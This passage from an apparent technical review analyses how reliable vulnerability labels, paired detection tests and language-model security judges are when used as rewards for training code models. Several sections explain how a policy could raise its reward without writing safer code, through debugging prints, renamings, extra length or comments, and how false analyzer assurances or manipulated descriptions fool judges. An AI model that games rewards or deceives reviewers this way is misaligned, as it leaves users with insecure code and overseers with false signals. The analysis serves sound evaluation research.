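*CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to filter labels. It collected 43,029 changed functions by searching GitHub for commits with security-related keywords. Keyword search is imprecise. For example, one commit to a computer game matched because its message mentioned a rule about when players may "attack" peaceful towns.

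Li and colleagues first removed test code by its file and function names. A language model then read the old and new versions of each remaining function, the commit message and the other functions in the commit. It scored from 0 to 4 how clearly the change fixed a vulnerability. They checked the results against 487 changes that they had labeled by hand:

| Functions kept | Number | Correct labels |
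|---|---|---|
| All | 43,029 | 28.7% |
| Score of 3 or more | 8,198 | 90.6% |
| Score of 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% |

The filter works well, but these figures imply that a threshold of 3 also discards about 40% of the real fixes. Each accuracy estimate is probably based on fewer than 100 functions, because most of the 487 changes score too low to be kept. The filter's task is also easier than a detector's, since the commit message often reveals the purpose of the change.

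Running the code gives stronger evidence for a label. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) started from crashes that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found by feeding programs unusual inputs. They rebuilt old versions of each program, confirmed that the input still caused the crash, and searched the project's history for the commit that stopped it. They reproduced 6,138 vulnerabilities in 311 C and C++ projects and also found errors in OSS-Fuzz's records. One record listed an edit to a README file as the fix for a memory error that developers repaired almost two years later.

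Mei and colleagues estimate from 300 hand-checked cases that 89.4% of the fixes they located are correct. Most of the errors are commits that stopped the crash without repairing the flaw, for instance by changing how the test ran. The checked cases came from simpler projects than are typical of the dataset, so the figure for the whole dataset may be lower.

ARVO identifies vulnerable programs more reliably than vulnerable functions, because only 54% of its fixes changed a function that was active when the program crashed. Its method also covers only flaws that cause a crash, which leaves out SQL injection and missing permission checks.

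*VulValidate* checks existing function labels by running the code. For each of the 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.0 rebuilt the old program, tried to trigger the flaw and repeated any successful attack on the fixed version. It confirmed 57.2% of the labels, rejected 19.0% and could not settle the rest. If the agent's decisions are right, between 57% and 81% of the labels are correct. Two of the researchers reviewed 581 decisions without knowing what the agent had concluded, and they agreed with at least 90% in every group.

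This result is more favorable than those of most of the manual audits, partly because the agent counted any real defect in the function, not only the reported one. On 92 BigVul functions, its judgments matched those of Risse and colleagues 77% of the time. Risse and colleagues agree with Croft and colleagues equally often, so human experts are no more consistent with each other than with the agent.

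Better labels help detectors only a little. *VulValidate* retrained five detectors on corrected labels, and F1 rose for four of them on each of two datasets. Li and colleagues trained small models on CleanVul and tested them on equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul. The best model was right 58% of the time, compared with 57% after training on PrimeVul and 50% for guessing.

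### What label errors do to a reward

These errors matter for training systems already in use. SecCoderX's detector was trained partly on CrossVul, and Chen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the C and C++ labels they sampled from that dataset were correct. GPT-4.1 was given CrossVul's labels when it wrote the analyses for fine-tuning, so some of those analyses may describe flaws that don't exist. The CWE attached to a function can also be wrong, as *R+R* (2025) found in a dataset built from BigVul and CVEfixes. For example, the zstd flaw is listed as a race condition, but it was actually a missing size check. A detector that relies on a named CWE would learn to look for the wrong kind of flaw.

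Random label errors mostly weaken the reward. When similar code is labeled vulnerable in one place and secure in another, the detector learns to distinguish vulnerable from secure code less sharply. Secure rollouts still receive higher rewards on average, so training still moves the model toward secure code, but more slowly.

Systematic errors are worse because the policy can learn from them. Commit-based labeling marks the new version of a function as secure whatever the commit changed, so a detector can come to treat any style common in recently patched code as a sign of security. The zstd commit added debugging messages, for example, and a Devign example from Croft and colleagues replaced a number with a named constant. Nobody has shown that a detector learned either habit, but the word-count classifier's score on BigVul shows how well a classifier can do with superficial cues.

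Suppose a detector has learned to mark database code as safe if it prints debugging messages. The policy writes eight versions of the lookup function. All eight join strings into the query, and two also print a message. GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73, the same advantage two parameterized queries would have received in their place, so the policy learns to print messages. Once all eight versions print messages, they all earn the full reward, even though an attacker can still read the whole user table.

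## Can detectors tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version?

A detector that relies on superficial cues can score well if the vulnerable and secure functions in a test come from different places. A harder test pairs each vulnerable function with its own fixed version, because the two share nearly all their superficial features. Most language models do badly on this test, usually flagging both versions or clearing both.

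A detector has a similar task during GRPO training, where eight versions of the lookup function may differ only in the line that builds the query. A detector that gives a function and its fix the same verdict will probably separate those versions poorly too.

### Four outcomes for each pair

Ding and colleagues included such a test in PrimeVul. They matched vulnerable functions with their fixed versions and kept the pairs that share at least 80% of their text. The detector sees one function at a time, without knowing which version it is. For the SQL lookup function, there are four possible outcomes:

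| Version that joins strings | Version with a placeholder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Cleared | Pair-correct |
| Flagged | Flagged | Both flagged |
| Cleared | Cleared | Both cleared |
| Cleared | Flagged | Reversed |

The shares of these outcomes determine the net score:

detection rate = pair-correct + both flagged

false-alarm rate = both flagged + reversed

net score = detection rate − false-alarm rate = pair-correct − reversed

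A detector's net score is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, so pairs in which it flags both versions cancel out. Suppose a detector gets 30 of 100 pairs right, flags both versions in 40, clears both in 20 and reverses the other 10. Its detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 50%, so its net score is 20 points, which equals the 30 pairs it got right minus the 10 it reversed. *CLEAR* (2026), which presents a detection system built from AI agents, uses a similar pair score that discounts reversed predictions.

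### What a guessing detector scores

Imagine a detector that ignores the code and flags every function with the same probability p. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, use this as their null model, the baseline that a useful detector has to beat. Its two verdicts on a pair are independent, so

both flagged = p²

both cleared = (1 − p)²

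pair-correct = reversed = p(1 − p)

Half of the functions in the test are vulnerable, so the null model's precision is 50%, and its detection rate is p. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × p / (0.5 + p), or 2p / (1 + 2p). These are its scores at different values of p:

| Share of functions flagged | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 0 | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
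| 90% | 9% | 9% | 0 | 64% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 67% |

None of the four detectors can tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version, but F1 is higher for the ones that flag more functions, and pair-correct is highest for a coin toss. Only the net score is zero for all four.

A detector can also score below a coin flip on pair-correct when neither can recognize a fix. A detector that bases its verdict entirely on the text both versions share always gives them the same verdict, so its pair-correct rate is 0%, while the coin's is 25%.

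In Ding and colleagues' 2024 test, GPT-4 did slightly better than chance at telling vulnerable functions from their fixed versions, even though it labeled fewer pairs correctly than random guessing did. GPT-4 labeled both functions correctly in 12.94% of pairs and reversed the labels in 8.33%, for a net score of about +5 points. Random guessing labeled 22.70% of pairs correctly and reversed 24.65%, for a net score of about −2.

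### Results for 68 language models

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on six sets of pairs, including PrimeVul's. They assembled the largest set themselves, with 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul, ARVO and other security fixes. For half of these pairs, someone had reproduced the vulnerability by running the program. They tested another 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on this set only.

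Every model received the same instructions and had to begin its answer with a verdict. It judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are the results of the seven main models on the pooled test, in percent except for the net score, which is in points:

| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
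| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 60.8 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, mainly because it flags 88% of all functions. Its F1 is only half a point above what flagging every function would score. Claude Opus 4.8 has a lower pair-correct rate than the far smaller Qwen3-8B, but it reverses far fewer pairs, so its net score is higher.

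The pattern holds across all 42 combinations of seven models and six tests. F1 rises and falls with the share of pairs in which the model flags both versions (rank correlation +0.86, where +1 means identical order). F1 is nearly unrelated to pair-correct (+0.16, and the margin of error includes zero). Net scores averaged over the six tests are 11 points each for Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 6 for GPT-5.2.

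For 37 of the 68 models, the net score on the pooled test is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is clearly above zero for another 30, at between 3 and 22 points, and clearly below zero for one. Some of the 37 flag nearly every function, and others flag almost none.

The models do respond to the code, but mostly to the parts that the fix did not change. If they were guessing at random, a model's verdicts on the two versions would be independent, but 64 of the 68 models gave both versions the same verdict more often than independence predicts. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 63% of functions. At that rate, independent guesses would flag both versions in 40% of pairs, but Claude flagged both in 53%.

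Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, had a net score of 20.5 points, about the same as Grok 4.3.

Training for security work didn't reliably help either. The seven open models with such training had net scores between −3 and +5 points. One is a version of Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO to detect vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues also used GRPO to train SecCoderX's detector. The ordinary Qwen3-4B flagged 40% of functions and had a net score of 10 points, while the trained version flagged 96% and scored 3. It may do better with the instructions it was trained on, which this test did not use.

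The low scores don't seem to come from how Cichoń and Dmitruk read the verdicts. When other language models read each full answer and decided what it concluded, pair-correct changed by only 0.1 points for the median model. Limiting answers to 1,024 tokens instead of 32,768 also made little difference for GPT-5.2, whose pair-correct rate fell by about two points, within the margin of error.

The test has other limits. All the functions are in C or C++, and every model received the same prompt, so a better prompt might raise the scores. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on these pairs, and many of the flaws may be impossible to recognize without the surrounding program. An agent that can explore and run a whole project has a much better chance of finding a vulnerability, but a detector used as a reward usually receives only the rollout.

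### Newer models and multi-step systems on PrimeVul

Newer models do only slightly better than GPT-4 did on PrimeVul's pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested five of them on a sample of 200 pairs and measured net scores of 14 points each for Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1, 7 for GPT-5.2, 5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4 scored about 5 points in 2024, with a different prompt and selection of pairs. The margins of error are around five points, so only Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1 look better than GPT-4.

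Some researchers have gained more by splitting the task into steps. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VulTriage*, give GPT-4o three kinds of additional information before it reaches a verdict:

- a plain-language description of the function's structure, including the order in which its parts can run and where its data goes
- descriptions and code examples of up to two relevant weaknesses from the CWE catalog
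- a summary of what the function does, written by GPT-4o itself

The table compares VulTriage with other systems on a set of 435 PrimeVul pairs. In VulTrial, four agents argue the case as in a courtroom. GPTLens uses one agent to propose vulnerabilities and another to rate them. RASM-Vul retrieves similar known vulnerabilities, and its figures come from a comparison by Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*. The net scores follow from the published results:

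| System | Model | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fine-tuned on pairs | CodeBERT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Step-by-step prompt | GPT-4o | 40 | 29 | 3 | 28.1 |
| GPTLens | GPT-4o | 44 | 28 | 4 | 57.6 |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 81 | 50 | 7 | 56.3 |
| RASM-Vul | DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | about 5 | 20 | 66.8 |
| VulTriage | GPT-4o | 147 | 29 | 27 | 69.1 |

When Tang and colleagues trained CodeBERT, a small code model, on equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, it learned to flag all of them, exactly like the null model with p = 100%. When they trained it on PrimeVul's natural mix, in which few functions are vulnerable, it classified both versions as not vulnerable in 386 of the 435 pairs.

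VulTriage has a much higher net score than the other systems with GPT-4o, so the additional information clearly helps. Its F1 barely reflects this, at only 2.4 points above the F1 from flagging every function. In a smaller test with 131 pairs, each of the three kinds of information helped. Leaving out the summary hurt results the most, reducing correct pairs from 55 to 42 and increasing reversed pairs from 3 to 18. But VulTriage still flags 54% of fixed functions and takes 34.5 seconds per function, which is slow for a reward that has to score thousands of rollouts.

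Wang and Huang report a far higher score for their system, Phoenix, which judged both versions correctly in 64.4% of 427 pairs. Its first agent compares the vulnerable and fixed versions, reads the official description of the flaw and the developer's commit message, and cuts the code down to the relevant lines. A second agent writes a specification that the fixed version meets and the vulnerable one violates. For the lookup function, it might require the database to treat a name containing a quotation mark as data. A third agent checks each version against the specification.

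This task is easier than detection because the specification already describes the flaw. Writing the specification requires the fix, and a new rollout has no known fix. Wang and Huang correctly point out that the third agent sees each version without the other, but it uses that specification to judge them. When the specification was removed, the system got 19.9% of pairs right, even though the first agent still used the fix to select the relevant lines. Phoenix's results are better evidence that models can check a precise security requirement than that they can find an unknown flaw.

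The step scorer SecCodePRM is another outlier. Its PrimeVul result would give it a net score of almost 94 points, more than three times VulTriage's, but its much weaker results on SVEN suggest that this performance doesn't carry over to other data.

Good results on PrimeVul may also reflect familiarity with a few projects. *SBVUL* (2026), which introduces a detector for individual vulnerable statements, could retrieve the source code for 414 of the 435 pairs, and 43% of them came from TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. Some labels are also debatable. Wang and Huang found two nearly identical copies of a function from the Ruby interpreter mruby, one labeled secure because it fixed a flaw and the other labeled vulnerable because of a different flaw.

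### What SecCoderX's detector scores on pairs

Wu and colleagues report precision, detection rate and F1 for SecCoderX's detector, but not its false-alarm rate. The missing figure can be calculated. If a test set has equal numbers of vulnerable and secure functions, then

false-alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision

The PrimeVul test has 870 functions. The detector's 80.69% detection rate corresponds to 351 of 435 vulnerable functions, so half of the test set is vulnerable. With a precision of 50.29%, the detector must also have flagged 347 of the 435 secure functions. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 79.8%, about 1 point below its detection rate.

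The detection rates for SVEN and ProSec also fit equal classes. Those for R2Vul fit 906 vulnerable functions out of 1,838, so that row uses the actual class sizes. (Treating R2Vul as balanced would give 44 points instead of 45.) The false-alarm rates and net scores in this table are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in Wu and colleagues' paper:

| Test set | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Net score, detector | Net score, untrained Qwen3-8B | Net score, GPT-4.1 |
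|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 80.7 | 79.8 | 62.0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| SVEN | 84.0 | 61.0 | 68.6 | 23 | 31 | 32 |
| ProSec | 89.2 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 21 | 31 | 25 |
| R2Vul | 71.0 | 26.0 | 71.8 | 45 | 26 | 27 |
| Average | 81.2 | 58.8 | 67.9 | 22 | 22 | 24 |

On PrimeVul, the detector's verdict carries almost no information about whether a function is secure. The best of the eight models in Wu and colleagues' comparison, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reached an F1 of 64.2%, below the 66.7% that flagging every function would earn. The detector's instructions had even named the weakness to look for.

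Training raised the detector's average F1 by 10 points, but its average net score stayed at 22 points. The detector flagged more code but did not get better overall at telling vulnerable functions from secure ones. Part of the decline on SVEN and ProSec may come from this lower threshold for flagging rather than from a lost ability to tell the two apart. Either cause has the same effect on the policy if the reward depends on a yes-or-no verdict.

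The net score improved only on R2Vul, the source of the detector's GRPO training data. The earlier fine-tuning data included examples from PrimeVul, but the detector evidently did not learn to recognize PrimeVul's fixes from them.

The detector that Weyssow and colleagues trained on R2Vul has the same problem. Its figures in Wu and colleagues' table imply a net score of 55 points on R2Vul, but only 6 on ProSec, 4 on SVEN and −1 on PrimeVul. Both detectors may have learned cues specific to R2Vul.

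The ProSec result is probably the most relevant to SecCoderX's policies, because language models wrote ProSec's programs. The detector's net score there was 21 points, well above zero, so training on its verdicts can still make a policy's code more secure. But the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 31, so by this measure it would have been a better source of rewards than the detector Wu and colleagues trained from it. A static analyzer supplied ProSec's labels, so both scores partly measure agreement with that analyzer.

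### Cues unrelated to the flaw

A detector whose verdict barely depends on the flaw must be relying on something else. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues found in 2020 that detectors often learn irrelevant features of a dataset, such as particular variable and function names.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six detectors for such cues. They edited functions in ways that don't change what the code does, and checked whether the detectors' accuracy changed. They used ten specific edits, plus an eleventh test that picked one of the ten at random for each function. The edits included:

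- giving the function or its parameters new names
- changing the order of the parameters
- adding spaces or comments, or removing all comments
- inserting code that never runs
- moving the function's code into a second function
- pasting code from the training set into a comment

On average, the edits lowered accuracy on Devign by 2.5 points and F1 on VulDeePecker's dataset by 4.3 points. The Devign drop is larger than it looks because the best detectors reach about 70% accuracy there, and labeling every function safe would reach 54%.

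Making the same edit to the training data recovered about two thirds of the loss. Training on a different edit made the average loss larger than training on unedited data did, by 30% on Devign and 78% on VulDeePecker's data. The detectors had learned to handle the particular edit in their training data, such as new parameter names, but not to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

A policy can make these edits too, and so earn a higher reward without writing safer code.

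Risse and Böhme also collected the fixed versions of Devign's vulnerable functions and tested the same six detectors on the resulting pairs. Average accuracy was below 50%, worse than guessing. On pairs, accuracy is 50% plus half the net score, so the average net score was negative. Devign doesn't include the fixed versions, so detectors trained on it could do well just by recognizing the kinds of functions in which vulnerabilities are common, without learning what a fix looks like. Many of the labels are wrong, which also pulls scores toward chance.

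Length is another possible cue. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled test, the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, because most fixes add something, such as a check. Always calling the shorter version vulnerable would therefore get those pairs right. (The paper also gives 91% for this rule, which doesn't match its count of pairs.) The rule fails on the SQL lookup function, whose fixed version is four characters shorter.

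The length rule needs both versions of a function, so a detector that sees one function at a time can't apply it directly. But a detector that associates extra code with security could give higher rewards to longer rollouts in a GRPO group.

In ordinary datasets such as BigVul, the vulnerable functions are often the longer ones, so a detector trained on such data can learn to flag long functions. When a vulnerable function is paired with its fix, the fixed function is usually longer, so this detector would tend to choose the wrong version. That could contribute to net scores below zero, but Risse and Böhme did not test this explanation.

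### A signal that the verdict does not use

A model may fail the paired test even if its internal calculations distinguish the two versions. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for this distinction in the activations, the numbers each layer of a model computes as it processes the code. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict which functions were vulnerable, and tested it only on projects that were not in its training data.

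They compared the probe with three other methods on six open models. The first two were the model's written verdict and the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether the function was vulnerable. The third was an activation oracle, a version of the model trained further to answer questions about activations. The table shows how often each method ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious than its fix, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score 50%.

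| Method | Range for the six models |
|---|---|
| Written verdict | 50–57% |
| Probability of "yes" | 45–55% |
| Activation oracle | 43–52% |
| Linear probe | 81–82% |

The activations contain information that the verdicts don't reflect. Llama-3.1-8B's written verdicts, for instance, were at chance, while a probe on its activations ranked 82% of pairs correctly. However, ranking is easier than detection because it doesn't require deciding how suspicious a function must be to be flagged. Cichoń and Dmitruk don't report how often the probe would be right when judging a single function on its own.

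The information also may not be about security. A classifier using only word frequencies ranked 73% of pairs correctly, and the length rule beat the probe. To rule out length, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at the 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe still ranked 78% of those pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the word-frequency classifier.

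This control is weaker than it seems. The vulnerable version is longer in only 125 of the 1,000 pairs. Even if all 125 were among the 564 pairs of similar length, the fixed version would be longer in the other 439, or 78%. Choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one would then do as well as the median probe. The paper's abstract gives a score of only 50% for length on these pairs, which is inconsistent with the paper's own counts. A difference of a few characters may be hard to detect from averaged activations, so the probe probably uses more than length, but this test can't measure how much more.

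On the 125 pairs in which the fix made the function shorter, the median probe was right only 55% of the time, close to chance. The probe therefore seems to detect code that fixes typically add, such as a bounds check, rather than the vulnerability itself. A reward based on it could favor programs with more checks whether or not they need them, and might miss a fix that replaces unsafe code with something shorter, like the one for the lookup function.

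It is also unclear whether the models use this signal. The probe was trained on labeled pairs, so it may have picked up a pattern in the activations that does not affect the model's own verdict. Testing this would require changing the activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether the verdict changes, which Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do.

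## How accurate are language-model judges on code written by models?

Paired tests use functions from the history of public projects, mostly in C and C++, whereas a security reward scores programs that the policy has just written. In October 2026, Le and colleagues reported the most direct test so far of a judge on model-written programs. GPT-5.2 read the source code and gave the right verdict on only 61% of the programs, and it flagged about half of the secure ones. This result gives little support to the idea that judges might do better on model-written programs because they are often short and self-contained.

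### Reading code and reading a record of its execution

GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote programs for CWEval's 119 tasks, in three runs each. CWEval's labeled security tests, not code review, determined the correct verdicts. Some judges saw the source code, and others saw an execution trace, which records what the program did on a test's input, including its return value, any errors, and side effects such as commands it tried to run.

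Rates are in percent, net scores in points and costs in US cents:

| Evidence | Source of the verdict | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net score | Accuracy | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | GPT-5-mini | 70.1 | 51.0 | 19 | 60.0 | 0.4 |
| Source code | GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 22 | 61.2 | 1.0 |
| Source code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.1 | 37.3 | 36 | 67.2 | 0.5 |
| Source code | CodeQL | 33.6 | 18.0 | 16 | 56.7 | 0 |
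| Trace | GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 19.9 | 57 | 78.3 | 0.2 |
| Trace | GPT-5.2 | 99.8 | 23.9 | 76 | 88.0 | 0.5 |
| Trace | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0 | 3.5 | 67 | 83.2 | 0.1 |
| Trace | Fixed rules | 97.4 | 2.3 | 95 | 97.5 | 0 |
| Trace | Fixed rules, then GPT-5.2 for unclear cases | 99.8 | 2.7 | 97 | 98.6 | 0.1 |

The net scores and the costs per verdict are calculated from the published figures. For GPT-5.2 on source code, a cost of about 1 cent per program, or $1.227 for all 119, fits the token counts (966 read and 615 written per program). The paper's text gives $1.227 as the cost "per example", which is far too much for that many tokens.

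About half of the cases were insecure, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 beat that by only 11 percentage points when judging source code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more accurate, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, and it cost half as much.

Every model did much better with traces, but they made different mistakes. GPT-5.2 caught nearly every successful attack but also flagged a quarter of the secure cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely flagged a secure case but missed 29% of the insecure ones.

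The gap between 61% and 88% overstates what a trace contributes by itself. CWEval supplied the attack, so a judge with a trace only had to recognize whether it had worked, while a judge with source code also had to think of the attack. Recognizing a successful attack after it has run is so easy that fixed rules do it better than any of the judges. During training, however, nobody supplies the right attack for each new rollout.

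CWEval's labels are also stricter on judges that read source code than on judges that read traces, because CWEval tests each program only for particular attacks. If a lookup function passes its SQL injection test but allows log injection, a judge that flags it is right, but the flag counts as a false alarm. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can disagree with CWEval because CWEval missed a vulnerability, so they used only inputs with known labels. This solves the problem for traces, which each cover a single input, but not for judges that read the whole program. The source-code judges' true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 50%, though nobody has measured by how much.

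### Why other studies found judges adequate

Two other studies report much better results. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, examined code models that look up similar examples before they write. They planted vulnerable examples in the collection and used DeepSeek-V2.5 to judge the resulting programs. Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, fine-tuned code models to write safer programs and measured the result with a small judge that they had also fine-tuned. The table compares the error rates, in percent:

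| Study | Judge | Authors of the programs | Source of the correct verdicts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | GPT-5.2, source code | Three GPT-5 models | Executed tests | 72 | 50 |
| Lin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2.5 | GPT-4o | Two researchers reading the code | 75–79 | 11–52 |
| Thang and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | Not stated | Security labels of unstated origin | 95 | Under 16 |

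Lin and colleagues write that manual inspection confirmed an accuracy of 77% to 81%, but their table shows a wider range, from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python. Two researchers checked 360 programs, between 81 and 95 per language, so the accuracy for each language has a margin of error of eight to ten points.

Accuracy also hides a large difference between languages. The published precision, detection rate and accuracy imply a net score of 67 points for Python but only 27 for C++. They also imply that about 78% of the sampled C++ programs were vulnerable. Flagging all of them would have been right 78% of the time, more often than the judge was. (The C++ sample may be unrepresentative. These figures imply that the judge flagged 73% of it, but it flagged only 48% of all GPT-4o's C++ programs in that setting.)

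For every program, Lin and colleagues also gave the judge descriptions of the flaws to look for, which a reward model normally lacks. This made the judge's task much easier than finding unknown flaws. A language model had extracted the descriptions from the vulnerable examples that GPT-4o had seen and from the known vulnerable and fixed versions of the same function. The judge answered "found" or "not found" for each description.

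Lin and colleagues also ran the same judge, with the descriptions, on the vulnerable and fixed versions in their dataset. It classified about 79% to 82% of them correctly, which corresponds to net scores of about 57 to 64 points. None of the 68 models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's paired test, which gave no such descriptions, scored above 22. The two datasets differ, but a gap that large suggests that much of the judge's accuracy came from the descriptions.

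The manual check is also limited, because the researchers read the code without running it. Both they and the judge may miss a flaw that is hard to see in the source, and the judge's verdict is then counted as correct.

The judge in *GoodVibe* has only 0.6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on labeled code cut its false-alarm rate from over 50% to under 16%, with a detection rate of 95%. This is good evidence that training can correct a judge that flags too much, at least on code like its training data. However, the flaws in such data can take little security knowledge to detect. One of the study's example prompts is a request for a C++ function that uses `strcpy`, together with a string that "will cause a buffer overflow", and a judge can detect that flaw by checking for a missing size limit.

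The choice of judge also changed the size of the measured improvement from fine-tuning. With the main judge, the share of C++ programs rated secure rose from 35.1% to 87.5%, a gain of 52 percentage points. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 46.1% to 75.5%, a gain of 29 points. For Java, the gains were 17 points with the main judge and 5 with GPT-5.2. Security improved according to all the judges.

GPT-5.2's verdicts also suggest that these programs were easier to judge than CWEval's. If a judge's error rates stay constant, then

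change in the share flagged = net score × change in the share that is vulnerable

The share of vulnerable programs can't fall by more than 100 points. A drop of 29 points in the share flagged therefore requires a net score of at least 29 on these C++ programs, compared with 22 on CWEval.

Judges outside security have also proved unreliable when their verdicts were checked by running code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studied a judge that predicted whether a new software test would catch a known wrong patch. After screening removed tests that rejected the correct patch, running the remaining tests contradicted 16 of the judge's 42 predictions (38%) that a test would catch the wrong patch. Among all the judged tests, including those removed, 30 of 61 such predictions were wrong. The judge classified seven flawed tasks as repaired by new tests,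 but only one had been.

### What else influences a judge's verdict

A judge's verdict can depend on things other than the program's security. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 16 studies of judges in software engineering, describes three known biases of language-model judges. Judges may favor an answer because of its position in a comparison, because it is long, or because a model wrote it. The bias toward model-written answers matters less under GRPO, since a model wrote every rollout in a group and an equal bonus for all of them cancels out, but the bias toward long answers remains because rollouts differ in length. He and colleagues also found little research on how strongly these biases affect judgments of software, and the existing studies often used only a few hundred samples and reached conflicting conclusions.

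The best measurements for security concern static analysis. Many systems show a judge the findings of a static analyzer along with the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether judges notice when those findings are wrong. They built an analyzer for C and C++ that lists risky operations and the checks that protect them. They then ran it on PrimeVul functions and changed some of its notes. A false assurance told the judge that a missing check was present in a vulnerable function. A false alarm told it that a check was missing from a fixed function. The table compares these with true notes about the same operations, in percent:

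| Judge | Vulnerable functions flagged, true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 → 64 | 67 → 79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87 → 90 | 37 → 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97 → 83 | 29 → 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 → 87 | 31 → 39 |

False assurances reduced detection by 11 points for deepseek-chat. The 14-point drop for deepseek-v4-pro is based on only 29 functions and isn't statistically significant. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, four of which lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and they improved it in two, apparently because the judges looked for the missing check and found it.

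The judges could often have caught the false assurances but didn't check them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Showing deepseek-chat the results of a separate check raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. The 6-point gain for qwen-plus was not significant.

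True notes raised accuracy by only 2 points in Liu and Gao's test, so giving a judge an analyzer's output has little benefit and some risk. The risk is greatest when the analyzer wrongly reports that something is safe. Analyzers also miss many vulnerabilities, and CodeQL found only a third of the insecure cases in Le and colleagues' test. However, Liu and Gao tested specific claims about individual checks, and a general report of "no findings" may have a weaker effect.

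Comments and framing can also change verdicts, but the evidence conflicts. Liu and Gao cite a study by Shahriar and colleagues in which details about the author, the wording of the task and earlier verdicts influenced all eight models tested. These cues mainly changed how readily a model flagged code, not how well it distinguished vulnerable code from secure code. In another study they cite, manipulated descriptions of code changes, refined repeatedly, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. A third study found no significant effect of misleading comments on frontier models in a test with 100 samples.

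When a judge's verdict is used as a reward, it matters whether the cue is in the judge's instructions or in the code's comments. The instructions are the same for every rollout in a group, so their wording mostly shifts all the verdicts together. The policy writes the comments, so they can differ between rollouts and raise the reward for some programs relative to others.

The judge's instructions still affect its accuracy. In a pilot test by Liu and Gao, the judge got 10 of 30 pairs right with a plain prompt, but only 5 or 6 when the analyzer's notes were presented as a checklist. Gains from better wording can also shrink on new code. Describing assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% in the first experiment, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be chance. Anyone who tries several prompts for a security judge and keeps the best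 one should therefore retest it on new programs.

Naming the wrong weakness can also do harm. In an experiment by Le and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote attacks on programs and found an apparent vulnerability in 27% of tasks when given no hint, 26% when given the correct CWE, and 17% when given a random wrong one. The model was attacking programs, not judging them, but rewards that name a target CWE, such as SecCoderX's, may have the same problem.

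### Why frontier models still find real vulnerabilities

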